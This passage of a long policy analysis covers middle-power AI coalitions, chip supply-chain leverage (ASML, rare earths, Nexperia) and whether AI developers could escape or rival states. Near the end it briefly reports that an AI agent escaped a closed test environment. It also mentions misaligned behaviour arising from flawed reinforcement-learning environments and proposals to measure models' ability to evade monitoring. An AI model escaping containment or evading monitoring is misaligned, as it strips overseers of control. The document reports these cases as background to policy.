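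Rich countries could afford the project, which at $125 billion a year would take about half a percent of the combined GDP of the EU, Canada and Australia. But they spend far less than that. Brookings contrasts national AI projects in the low billions with more than $700 billion in capital spending by American companies. In November 2026, Xinhua reported, the European Commission's president put the cost of seven planned AI computing centres at about €30 billion, little more than a tenth of Leicht's estimate for chips and data centres. Leicht also expects the price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay, which would bring the project he priced in June to $600 billion by December.

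The laboratory would also depend on American chips, which Washington could refuse to export. Leicht proposes that members threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment and materials in return. An older proposal, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), suggests a US-led partnership in which allies pool money for shared frontier infrastructure. That might secure access for the allies, but they would not set the terms.

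Leicht rejects cheaper versions of the project. He argues that a laboratory a few months behind the visible frontier can't help if Washington withholds the best models, and that members could buy American models if it doesn't. This overlooks short interruptions like the 18 days in June, when a slightly weaker model would have been a useful substitute for many purposes. Woodward and Rogoyski prefer a mixture of negotiated access, open-weight models, domestic control over running AI, and pooled regional capability. Even Leicht doesn't expect governments to fund the full project. In *The Future's Not Set*, a response to Leicht's essay, guywj worries that the essay could become a case for doing nothing.

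### Rules without much force

Shared market rules need far less money, and many governments already have early versions of them. Schwab and colleagues examined what 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, had adopted or proposed by 30 July 2026 in four areas: assessing severe risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen had provisions in at least three areas, and eleven in all four. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required developers to have their models evaluated, and almost no evaluation body had the power to act on its findings.

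These governments could agree on a common form for incident reports fairly soon, because they already use similar concepts. They have much less to threaten a developer with. Leicht, whose critique Schwab and colleagues set out, thinks this approach has failed because the EU has repeatedly delayed its AI Act and no international instrument can bind an American government determined to control AI development at home. He wants middle powers to regulate how people use AI instead.

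Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that European rules change little elsewhere, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and write fuller documentation for Europe. The opposing view is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that making a separate version for each market would cost too much. If that is right, a coalition with a large market could influence models worldwide, but only by regulating the model rather than its documentation.

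### Who could be a neutral verifier

Verification requires skilled people more than capital. Astralis Foundation and a partner offered about $10 million in autumn 2026 for work on middle powers, including their possible roles as independent evaluators and neutral verifiers. Singapore has already brought American and Chinese researchers together to agree on priorities for safety research.

It may be hard to find a country that is both skilled at evaluating AI and neutral. Britain's AI Security Institute is among the most experienced evaluators, but it tested Kimi K3 jointly with an American government body, so Beijing could reasonably see it as part of the American side. Singapore or Switzerland might be more acceptable, but would need to train many more specialists. A team from several countries could help if each superpower could veto some members but not all.

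### Sceptics and replies

Gideon Rachman is sceptical of middle-power coalitions. In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), published days after the leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen, he argues that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse.

In September, Brookings accepted much of that diagnosis but still argued that middle powers should act together. In October, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argued that more middle powers were recognising the need to cooperate and that Britain should help. In December, Krasodomski (2026) argued in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain should use its G20 presidency to promote global guardrails, but conceded that this would need US and Chinese support.

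No coalition of middle powers has yet made a superpower or a leading AI developer accept terms it disliked, so the sceptics are right about the present. But middle powers' dependence on them is also the reason to form a coalition, and buying AI jointly requires much less unity than running a shared laboratory. On this evidence, joint contracts and common reporting rules are plausible within a few years, but a shared frontier laboratory is unlikely without further shocks.

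### Planning value for a middle power

Governments are most likely to change how they sign their next AI contract. A government could agree on notice and continuity terms with its neighbours before negotiating, and keep the right to join a purchasing pool later. This would require little more than lawyers' time. Leicht recommends offering data-centre capacity directly to AI companies in return for equal access, because a company with large investments in France has a reason to lobby against cutting France off. The offer would be stronger if the capacity were available quickly, since the Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life.

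For now, governments could pay a small team to settle who would lead a joint laboratory, where it would get its electricity and what a member would forfeit by leaving. They need not fund the laboratory itself yet. Any of three developments would justify spending more: an order that restricts access to AI models but exempts American users, a decision by Japan, South Korea or Britain to join, or a growth in the lag between open-weight models and the best closed ones to a year or more. Announcing the laboratory too early could make things worse, because the United States might restrict chip exports before the members had bought any chips.

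### Planning value for Washington and Beijing

American officials could give allies much less reason to build a rival laboratory by including a notice period and an exemption process for them in any future order restricting access to American models. These provisions would slow the American response somewhat in an emergency. Officials could also try to split a coalition by making separate offers to its members, but they need many of the same governments to help enforce chip controls. The development for them to watch is allied governments moving essential services off American models, which would be hard to reverse once the contracts were signed.

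Beijing's main decision is how freely to let Chinese companies release open-weight models. Each strong release makes an American cut-off less threatening to middle powers, but also weakens the case for an allied laboratory that could compete with China's own. China would gain from a coalition that made its members less dependent on the United States, but lose from one that restricted developers everywhere. It could also name the countries whose inspectors it would accept, so that those governments would know whether training inspectors was worth the money.

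## Countries that control a step in the chip supply chain

The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have more leverage over Washington and Beijing than most middle powers do, because nobody can currently make the best AI chips in large numbers without their machines, materials and memory. In this scenario, one or more of them changes a superpower's decisions about AI by withholding supplies or threatening to. Chatham House advises governments to trade scarce capabilities of this kind for guaranteed long-term access to advanced models. Their bargaining power depends on the other side believing that they could refuse to supply.

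### From design to finished chip

Engineers design an AI chip with specialised software, mostly from American companies such as Synopsys and Cadence. A factory, usually in Taiwan, then builds the chip on a silicon wafer, layer by layer. For each layer, a machine coats the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical that comes mostly from Japan, according to *Lithography War* by the pseudonymous lithography engineer @lithos_graphein (2026). A lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto the coating, and other machines etch the pattern and add new material. Tokyo Electron in Japan and Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States make much of this other equipment. After many such rounds, a packaging plant joins the chip to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the chip from sitting idle. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung,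 make most of that memory, and the American company Micron is the other main supplier.

Lithography is the step that the fewest companies can supply. Only ASML of the Netherlands and Canon and Nikon of Japan can build the machines, according to Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?*, and ASML had about 93% of the market around 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Key chipmaking tools are missing from China's new list*. Only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. These have no alternative for chips at five nanometres and below, the class that includes the best AI chips, as Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) explain in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines print coarser patterns. Chinese factories have used them to make seven-nanometre chips by exposing each wafer several times, which costs more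 and spoils more chips.

China is still far from replacing even the older machines. HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* puts planned Chinese output at about 5 machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML shipped 131 of its immersion systems, the most capable DUV type, in one year. The Chinese machines also rely on foreign components, mainly from Japan.

ASML has foreign suppliers too. Its subsidiary Cymer, in California, makes light sources for its machines, and ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes all advanced Dutch and Japanese tools as relying on some American technology. Washington can therefore threaten ASML, which gives the Netherlands its leverage.

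### Three quantities that determine leverage

Leverage is the ability to change someone's decision by threatening to withhold a supply. It depends on how much each month without the supply harms the target, how long the target needs to find a substitute, and how much the cutoff harms the state that imposes it, including through retaliation.

If a country cuts off supply, the target's total loss is roughly the monthly harm multiplied by the number of months between its stocks running out and a substitute arriving. A target with a year's stock that needs a year to find a substitute loses almost nothing. A large market share is evidence that finding a substitute would take a long time, but it is little evidence of the monthly harm or the size of the target's stocks. The target will give in to a threat only if it expects to lose more from the cutoff than from the concession. It will believe the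 threat only if the country making it stands to gain more than it would lose by carrying it out.

### Stopping sales or stopping service

A country that controls a step in the supply chain can often choose which part of the supply to stop. The Dutch government could bar ASML from selling new DUV machines to China, or from servicing those already there. More than 300 are thought to be running in Chinese factories, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). These machines matter to AI because they are used to make Huawei's AI chips. In *The Lithography Loophole*, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) expect them to be able to print millions of high-end chips in 2026.

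This example assumes that 300 machines are working and that China would otherwise add 60 a year, an invented figure. If sales stop, the fleet stays at 300 and the shortfall grows by 60 machines a year. If servicing stops, the effect depends on how well China can maintain the machines alone. Some experts told ChinaTalk that all the machines would stop working within a year. But ASML's field engineers in China are mostly Chinese and would still be available to hire. *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools*, from Tom's Hardware, also reports that independent engineers already install and calibrate upgrades. The table therefore includes a case in which 30% of the machines fail over the first year and local engineers keep the rest running. It measures lost output in machine-years (one machine out of use for one year), and the servicing rows cover only machines already installed.

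| Measure | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales stop | 7.5 | 30 | 120 | 270 |
| Sales stop, but China has 90 machines in storage | 0 | 0 | 7.5 | 67.5 |
| Servicing stops and every machine fails within a year | 37.5 | 150 | 450 | 750 |
| Servicing stops and 30% of machines fail within a year | 11.25 | 45 | 135 | 225 |

Stopping service does more damage in the first two years in both cases, but if local engineers save 70% of the fleet, stopping sales does more after about two years and four months. The row with 90 machines in storage is realistic, since Benchmark.pl's *Chiny wykupiły maszyny na zapas. Mogą mieć ich setki* (2026) reports that China has been buying and storing as many as 90 ASML machines a year. In this example, that stock would protect China from a sales ban for 18 months, and engineers could also strip the stored machines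 for parts.

Parts are probably a bigger problem for China than labour. ASML's *Customer support* page promises to fill more than 99% of requests for parts within 24 hours, which suggests that factories need them often. The lasers that light a DUV machine wear out, and they come from Cymer or Gigaphoton in Japan. If Gigaphoton kept delivering, a Dutch halt would be much less effective. RSLaser, a Beijing company, might also replace some of the lasers.

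Ending servicing in China could cost the Dutch more than the $1–1.5 billion a year in revenue that ASML earns from it. IO+ warns that up to $9 billion of Chinese sales could be at risk, and it would be hard to end servicing without losing sales, because few customers would buy a machine that its maker refuses to repair.

Commentators also disagree about whether stopping service would backfire. @lithos_graphein argues that it would leave Chinese toolmakers with some 350 machines to take apart, along with the operating data that ASML uses to improve its designs. Gilli and colleagues are more sceptical about copying, at least for EUV, because a machine reveals its components and some design choices, but not the experience of making thousands of processes work together or the relationships with suppliers. Their argument seems stronger for building a competitive rival to ASML than for keeping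 existing machines running, which takes much less knowledge. If the Dutch government stopped service, Chinese firms would probably learn to maintain their existing machines before they could build a rival to ASML.

### China's rare-earth controls

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, and China refines more than 90% of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In April 2025 Beijing began requiring a licence for each export of seven of them, including dysprosium and terbium, which go into the strong magnets in electric vehicles, wind turbines and missiles. In October it added five more and extended the rules to goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, a method the United States had long used for semiconductors.

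Beijing then suspended the October rules for a year as part of a wide-ranging deal after Trump and Xi met. In November 2026 it extended the suspension by only two months, to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). A separate suspension of curbs on exports of minerals such as gallium and germanium to the United States runs until 27 January, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). The licensing requirement for the first seven metals has stayed in force throughout.

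China is in a strong position on all three measures. Its customers need the metals, they would take years to build enough refineries, and China would lose little revenue by cutting them off. Unlike ASML, China does not depend on anyone else's machines to use this leverage. Beijing suspends its export rules for short periods instead of repealing them, so it can still threaten a cut-off while customers get most of what they need. But each renewal also reminds customers to look for other suppliers.

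### The Dutch government and Nexperia

Nexperia, which is headquartered in the Netherlands and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple transistors in bulk for cars, phones and solar panels. The United States had already put Wingtech on a trade blacklist, and at the end of September 2025 it extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by a blacklisted firm. Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, had resisted changes that would have shielded the company. The Dutch economics ministry took control from Zhang one day after it became clear that the rule would cover Nexperia (van Gerven, 2025, *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia*). The ministry used the Goods Availability Act and said the decision was its own, but the law firm Baker McKenzie thinks the wider geopolitical context is hard to ignore.

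China responded with an export control that applied only to Nexperia's sites in China. About 70% of the company's shipments had come from one plant in Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. Honda had to stop making some vehicles, and Mercedes-Benz searched for other suppliers, according to ClickOrlando's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* (2026). Beijing lifted the block after Trump and Xi met in late October. By 7 November, the Dutch were ready to shelve their order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nexperia Spat Eases as Chip Flows Open Door to Dutch Retreat* (2025). They later gave up control as a "show of goodwill".

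The Dutch had legal control of Nexperia, but most of its products passed through a plant that China controlled. The chips were cheap and technically ordinary, but carmakers cannot finish a car without them, so the monthly harm far exceeded their price. The dispute also shows how quickly both sides start looking for substitutes. The Chinese unit began seeking other wafer suppliers within months and had gradually rebuilt its supply chain by September 2026. *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026) reports that in November Nexperia was seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and others over that rival chain. Nexperia may also be split up. According to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026), Wingtech says the court-appointed officials now overseeing Nexperia proposed separating its Chinese operations, but the officials deny planning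 this.

### American pressure on Dutch and Japanese exports

In 2019, under heavy American pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China. Chinese companies bought DUV machines instead, spending more than $13 billion on them between 2024 and early 2026. The Dutch government restricted some DUV models in 2023, and by spring 2024 the US government was asking it to stop the servicing of machines in China as well, according to Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024).

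The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would give allies 150 days to adopt American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools. If they did not, Washington would impose its own rules on their companies. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), the text before a House committee that month, allowed 240 days, with one possible extension of 60. It would let Washington claim authority over foreign products containing any amount of controlled American content, and it would expire after five years.

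A Dutch ministry spokesperson called such reach "unacceptable between partners", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. By 8 December the bill was attached to the annual defence legislation, but Senator Ruben Gallego expected it might slip into 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The Dutch trade minister was travelling to Washington to argue against it. The Dutch have spent seven years negotiating over how much of ASML's business to give up, and have not publicly demanded anything from Washington in return.

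### Why holders seldom use their position

The Dutch are cautious partly because they depend on the United States. If ASML defied an American order, Washington could cut off its access to American technology, fine it or seize its assets. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea also rely on American military protection, so threatening the United States would risk much more than a company's revenue.

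Using a chokepoint also encourages customers to replace it. After the 2019 decision, China kept working on EUV and had reportedly built a prototype by December 2025, though CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) puts commercial use no earlier than 2030. According to Zhang's *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (2026), ASML's finance chief says the MATCH Act would speed up Chinese alternatives. ASML has a financial interest in making this argument, but it fits what happened with EUV. @lithos_graphein thinks China will remain behind for much longer as long as it can keep buying some Western machines, because no domestic rival can then win customers. On this view, cutting off sales would shorten the time that supplier countries have leverage over China.

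Companies can also resist their own governments. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China, and few of its machines go to customers in Europe. Under new Chinese decrees, foreign companies could face heavy penalties if they break contracts to obey foreign sanctions. ASML could therefore be punished in China if it obeyed a Dutch order to stop servicing machines there, and at home if it refused.

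### If the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea acted together

The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could make up for some of each other's weaknesses by forming a coalition. Japan could keep Gigaphoton's lasers from undermining a Dutch halt to new lithography machines, and could withhold the components that China's own lithography machines need. South Korea could withhold memory. Chipmakers need memory for every AI chip they finish, so this would affect customers sooner than a halt to new lithography machines, which takes a year or more to reach them.

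The three could ask Washington for advance notice of any cut-off of AI models, with service continuing in the meantime, and for a vote on export rules that cover their own companies. They could ask Beijing for long-term rare-earth licences and an end to bans aimed at single companies. They might also require every buyer of an advanced lithography machine to report how many AI chips it makes. Both superpowers would dislike that condition, but the reports would provide some of the records that a joint agreement on AI would need.

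These countries' safest threat against Washington is to keep selling to China. This costs them no revenue, and American chip controls work poorly without their cooperation. European governments resisted similar pressure in 1982, when the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. The European governments told companies to carry on, and Washington withdrew the sanctions within months. ChinaTalk doubts the comparison holds, because the pipeline mattered to Europe's energy security, while tool sales matter mainly to a few companies. Allied governments also didn't break with Washington over its threats to annex Greenland or the June cut-off of Anthropic's models.

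A halt to supplies for American AI companies would be far more forceful. The three could hold back memory first, then parts and engineers for the EUV machines that print American chips. Those machines need many technicians, and ASML has told the Dutch government that it can switch the machines off remotely, according to Evertiq's *ASML*. But many of the machines are in Taiwan and in South Korea's own factories, and American AI companies are among SK Hynix's most important customers, so a halt would hurt the coalition's own members within weeks.

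This kind of pressure could technically last for years, because the United States has no EUV manufacturer, although it could start from Cymer and ASML's other American operations, and Micron could quickly replace only part of the missing memory. Politically, the pressure would probably last for weeks or a few months. The Dutch were ready to retreat over Nexperia after less than six weeks, when their opponent had threatened car production, not national defence. If American companies had two months of memory in stock and the coalition broke after three months, they would be short of memory for one month.

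Washington would try to split the three. Under the House text, officials could lift American controls from any country that adopted equivalent ones, so each member could escape them by acting alone. South Korea might not need to, since the bill targets makers of equipment, not memory. Washington could also add tariffs, restrict design software or raise doubts about its troop commitments. Beijing could restrict rare earths again, or block exports from the memory plants that Samsung and SK Hynix run in China, much as it did at Dongguan. It could also offer one member an exemption. Japan and South Korea would have to overcome past disputes with each other. In 2019, Japan tightened controls on exports of three chipmaking materials to South Korea during a dispute over wartime labour.

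A joint refusal to adopt some American rules is therefore plausible, and the MATCH Act gives the Dutch and Japanese a reason to prepare one. A joint halt to supplies for the United States is very unlikely unless Washington does something much worse to its allies than it did in 2026.

### What to settle before a crisis

The Dutch government needs to decide in advance whether ASML should obey an American order to stop servicing its machines, and who would pay any penalties. It could draft an order telling companies to honour their contracts, like those of 1982, along with a compensation scheme. Japan has to decide whether its laser and component makers would follow a Dutch halt or fill the gap. South Korea mainly has to decide who would get memory first if it had to ration it, and how much production it can safely leave in China.

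All three should also find out where each important company does its assembly, testing and repairs. A small team could do this in a few months. If Dutch ministers had given enough weight to the 70% of shipments that left Dongguan, they might have secured other supplies before acting, or not acted at all. Large stocks of American parts could provoke an American ban.

American officials should estimate how many AI chips their companies could finish after a month without Korean memory or Dutch spare parts, and compare that loss with the gain from a forced halt to servicing in China. If they want the allies to stay separate, negotiating one set of rules with them is safer than giving them all the same deadline. Chinese officials should watch Japanese decisions on lasers and components at least as closely as Dutch decisions on machines.

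Joint objections to the MATCH Act would be weak evidence of a coalition, since governments can complain together without giving anything up. It would be stronger evidence if the three countries issued matching licence rules on the same day or set up a shared fund to compensate companies for lost sales. The clearest early sign would be one of them turning down an American exemption because the others had not received it.

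## AI companies that escape or rival states

In this scenario, a leading AI developer is a transnational frontier developer, a company whose staff, computing, owners and customers span so many countries that no single government can direct it. No such company existed in December 2026. By contrast, the Dutch government can give orders to ASML because the company's main factories and many of its engineers are in the Netherlands.

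A company that a government can still control doesn't belong in this category, however wealthy it is. Google is worth more than most countries produce in a year, but American courts and regulators can still tell it what to do. A company that a state has captured follows that state's orders even if it does business worldwide, and one that moves to a friendlier state is still subject to that state's government.

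If a government uses every legal power it has against a developer and the developer can still train and sell its best models elsewhere, that government cannot direct it. For a developer to count as transnational, this would have to be true of every government, including the American one.

Directing a company is harder for a government than stopping it, because directing it requires control of most of its operations, while stopping it requires control of just one part that the company cannot replace. Spreading operations across countries therefore makes a company harder to direct, but can also increase the number of governments able to stop it.

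### Actors in world politics

In their 2023 *Foreign Affairs* essay *The AI Power Paradox*, the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman argued that technology companies had become geopolitical actors. Because these companies controlled the most advanced AI, Bremmer and Suleyman wanted them to take part in writing the rules alongside governments.

AI companies have since begun to discuss AI rules directly with governments. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the UN Security Council for shared standards on frontier AI, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Later that month Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia joined President Trump at the White House for a voluntary accord on AI safety. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes the accord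 as four layers of oversight, including internal controls, outside audits and scrutiny by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

A company can bargain with governments and still be subject to one, as oil companies and banks have been for a century. By *The Technopolar Paradox* (2025), Bremmer had come to worry less about companies escaping the American state than about them merging with it. A developer could escape only if companies also held the knowledge needed to build frontier AI, could move, and needed states less than states needed them.

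### Who holds the knowledge

The first premise is mostly true. Governments rely on developers to explain what new models can do, and no government has built a frontier model. The knowledge can also move easily between organizations, because a few thousand people hold much of it. Suleyman was running the start-up Inflection AI when the 2023 essay appeared, and the following March he and most of its staff left for Microsoft.

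The mobility of AI researchers weakens any one company's position, because rivals can hire them. Chinese models also trail the best American ones by only months. A company that fled a government would therefore leave behind competitors with much of the same knowledge. Its employees would still have citizenships, families and passports, which a government can use to put pressure on them.

### Manus leaves China

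The Chinese start-up Butterfly Effect attracted worldwide attention in March 2025 with Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as research and data analysis. The American investment firm Benchmark soon led a $75 million funding round in the company. By that summer Butterfly Effect had moved its headquarters and core engineers to Singapore and laid off much of its staff in China. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy the company for a reported $2 billion or more and said no Chinese ownership would remain.

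China continued to assert authority over the company after it left. In January 2026 the commerce ministry began examining whether the sale complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and foreign investment. In March the *Financial Times* reported that China had barred two of the founders from leaving the country. In April China's main planning agency prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to undo it.

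Manus built its agent largely on other developers' models, so it had no giant data centres to leave behind when it moved out of China. That should have made the move easy, but China could still reach its founders and claim authority over technology they had developed there. The move also brought scrutiny from the US, where the Treasury had reportedly asked whether Benchmark's investment broke American rules on funding Chinese AI.

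TikTok is closer to the definition, although it is not a frontier developer. It had headquarters in Los Angeles and Singapore, and international investors held most of its Chinese parent, ByteDance. Neither government could direct the whole company, but the United States still forced a restructuring of its American business, and China could have blocked the deal by refusing to allow the transfer of its recommendation algorithm.

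### Friendly jurisdictions and orbit

A developer could shift most of its computing power abroad without moving its old data centres. If it started with all its computing power at home, doubled the total every year and built all the new capacity abroad, its home country would have half of the total after one year and an eighth after three. The economist Raymond Vernon observed that foreign investors have the most leverage before they build, because afterwards the host country holds the asset. AI chips become outdated within a few years, so a developer can negotiate again each time it replaces them.

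AI companies that build abroad can still depend on the American government for access to new chips. OpenAI and its partners are building a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, on a campus planned for five gigawatts, and the chips need American export licences. The host country must also supply the power, and few countries can spare that much, since one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Data centres in friendly countries can also be attacked, as happened in March 2026, when Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

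Some companies want to put data centres in orbit, where sunlight is almost constant and there are no local residents to oppose construction. Google plans to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027. In January 2026, SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites for computing. It has since merged with the AI developer xAI.

A one-gigawatt data centre in orbit would need about 2.5 square kilometres of solar panels, assuming they convert 30% of the sunlight near Earth, which delivers about 1,360 watts per square metre. Nearly all of that power becomes heat, which a satellite in a vacuum can only radiate away. Radiators at 27°C that emit from both sides shed about 830 watts per square metre, so the data centre would also need about 1.2 square kilometres of them. Google estimates that launch prices would have to fall to about $200 per kilogram, which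 might happen by the mid-2030s, for the cost of launching such a system to be comparable to the energy costs of a data centre on Earth.

Companies are also subject to law in orbit. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, states must authorise and supervise what their companies do in space, and the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it. A company could try to register its satellites in a lenient state, as shipowners do with ships, but it would still need rockets, radio frequencies and ground stations. SpaceX's application is evidence that it needs a government's permission.

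### Who needs whom

In the two endings of CFG's *Big AI* scenario, American companies have leverage over Europe only when it has no substitute for their services. In *Silicon blackmail*, American firms threaten to leave the European Union over its regulations. The European Commission refuses to back down, the firms suspend their services, and Europe struggles to keep essential digital systems running. In *The agent economy*, one American company leaves, but a European developer sells a competitive model and the other four American firms stay.

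Even in *Silicon blackmail*, the companies defy Brussels, not Washington, where officials take their side. The real balance of power in 2026 looks similar. In June, a single letter from the Commerce Department made Anthropic switch off its two newest models worldwide. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) explains how the president could go further by using the Defense Production Act to direct scarce computing to a government project, effectively banning frontier training elsewhere without nationalising any company. Whether this would survive without approval from Congress or the courts is contested.

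Developers also need protection. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing model weights. A developer that escaped every government would have to defend itself against all of their intelligence services.

The third premise is therefore false for the United States today and partly true for countries that depend on American models. It could become true more widely if governments let one company's AI run their tax systems, hospitals and armed forces, because they could then hardly punish the company without hurting themselves. A developer would also need less from states if its AI could defend the company's networks and design its chips. But it would still need factories to make those chips, and a government that noticed in time could seize them. A fully transnational developer looks very unlikely within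 the next few years, though a company that plays two or three host governments against one another is quite plausible.

### Limits that laboratories set for one another

Companies could also rival states without leaving them, by writing the rules for AI themselves. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits on capability, and that each promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, developed the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew, and a laboratory would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one.

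OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Researchers often use its logarithm, called loss. Lower is better for both.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss alone is a poor limit. Developers measure loss after pretraining, when a model has learned from large amounts of text, so the figure excludes what the model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it practises tasks and receives rewards.

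The figures support this objection. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan's other two objections are that a laboratory could respond by altering its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable, or by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan would also measure capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI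 speeds up AI research. The combination would be harder to game, but interpreting tests of finished models takes more judgement than reading a loss figure, so rivals would have more to dispute.

### What the laboratories could enforce

Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman did not propose a first limit, name anyone to check compliance or set a penalty. OpenAI did pause training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a closed test environment, so a company can evidently restrain itself for a while. Keeping to a limit while a competitor exceeds it would be much harder. In July, employees of leading laboratories, 1,134 in all, signed a statement about the pressure not to slow down alone.

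Outside inspectors could at least detect cheating. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, commits the company to giving evaluators much the same access as employees. He also relies on competition for staff to spread safety practices, because recruits who choose Anthropic for a practice tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in it. This may spread a cheap practice, but it seems too weak to make a company give up a model worth billions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that a company trying to lead by example also pushes its rivals to race.

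The strongest penalty companies could impose on a violator would be to cut off its computing power. Some are already in a position to do this, since Google and Amazon both supply computing to Anthropic. But competitors who jointly refuse to supply another company risk an antitrust suit, and they could not cut off developers in China this way. A limit that binds only American laboratories would start to fail once Chinese developers reached it, probably within months.

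A common limit on the pace of AI development tends to protect whoever is ahead when it takes effect. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. That doesn't make the safety argument wrong, but it is a good reason for someone other than the leading companies to set the limit.

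### What competition law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement can be illegal even if its purpose is safety. A society of engineers had stopped its members from competing on price, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the society, holding that it could not defend the agreement by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

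European competition law expressly covers agreements that limit technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. An agreement to make AI safer has a better purpose, and the law exempts some agreements that benefit consumers, but the AI companies would have to prove that theirs qualified.

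According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), subscribers to AI services have already sued, claiming that the four companies agreed to slow down. They say the companies reached the agreement largely on 12 September, when Amodei published an essay urging cooperation and the leaders of the other three responded favourably in public. The plaintiffs accept that each company may lawfully slow down on its own. Pachocki's version, in which each laboratory adopts the limits individually, is legally safer than a contract, but the plaintiffs treat public statements as evidence of a deal.

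Companies can lawfully lobby together for a limit that the government then imposes. They can also ask the government to protect them from antitrust suits. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives companies a defence if they act under a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors, and federal officials used it in 2020 to coordinate suppliers of medical equipment. AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration called this request "moat-digging". So even private rule-making would depend on the government, at least in the United States. AI companies could plausibly share measurements and inspect one another soon, but a private limit that holds back a valuable model for long is implausible.

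### If the counterpart is a company

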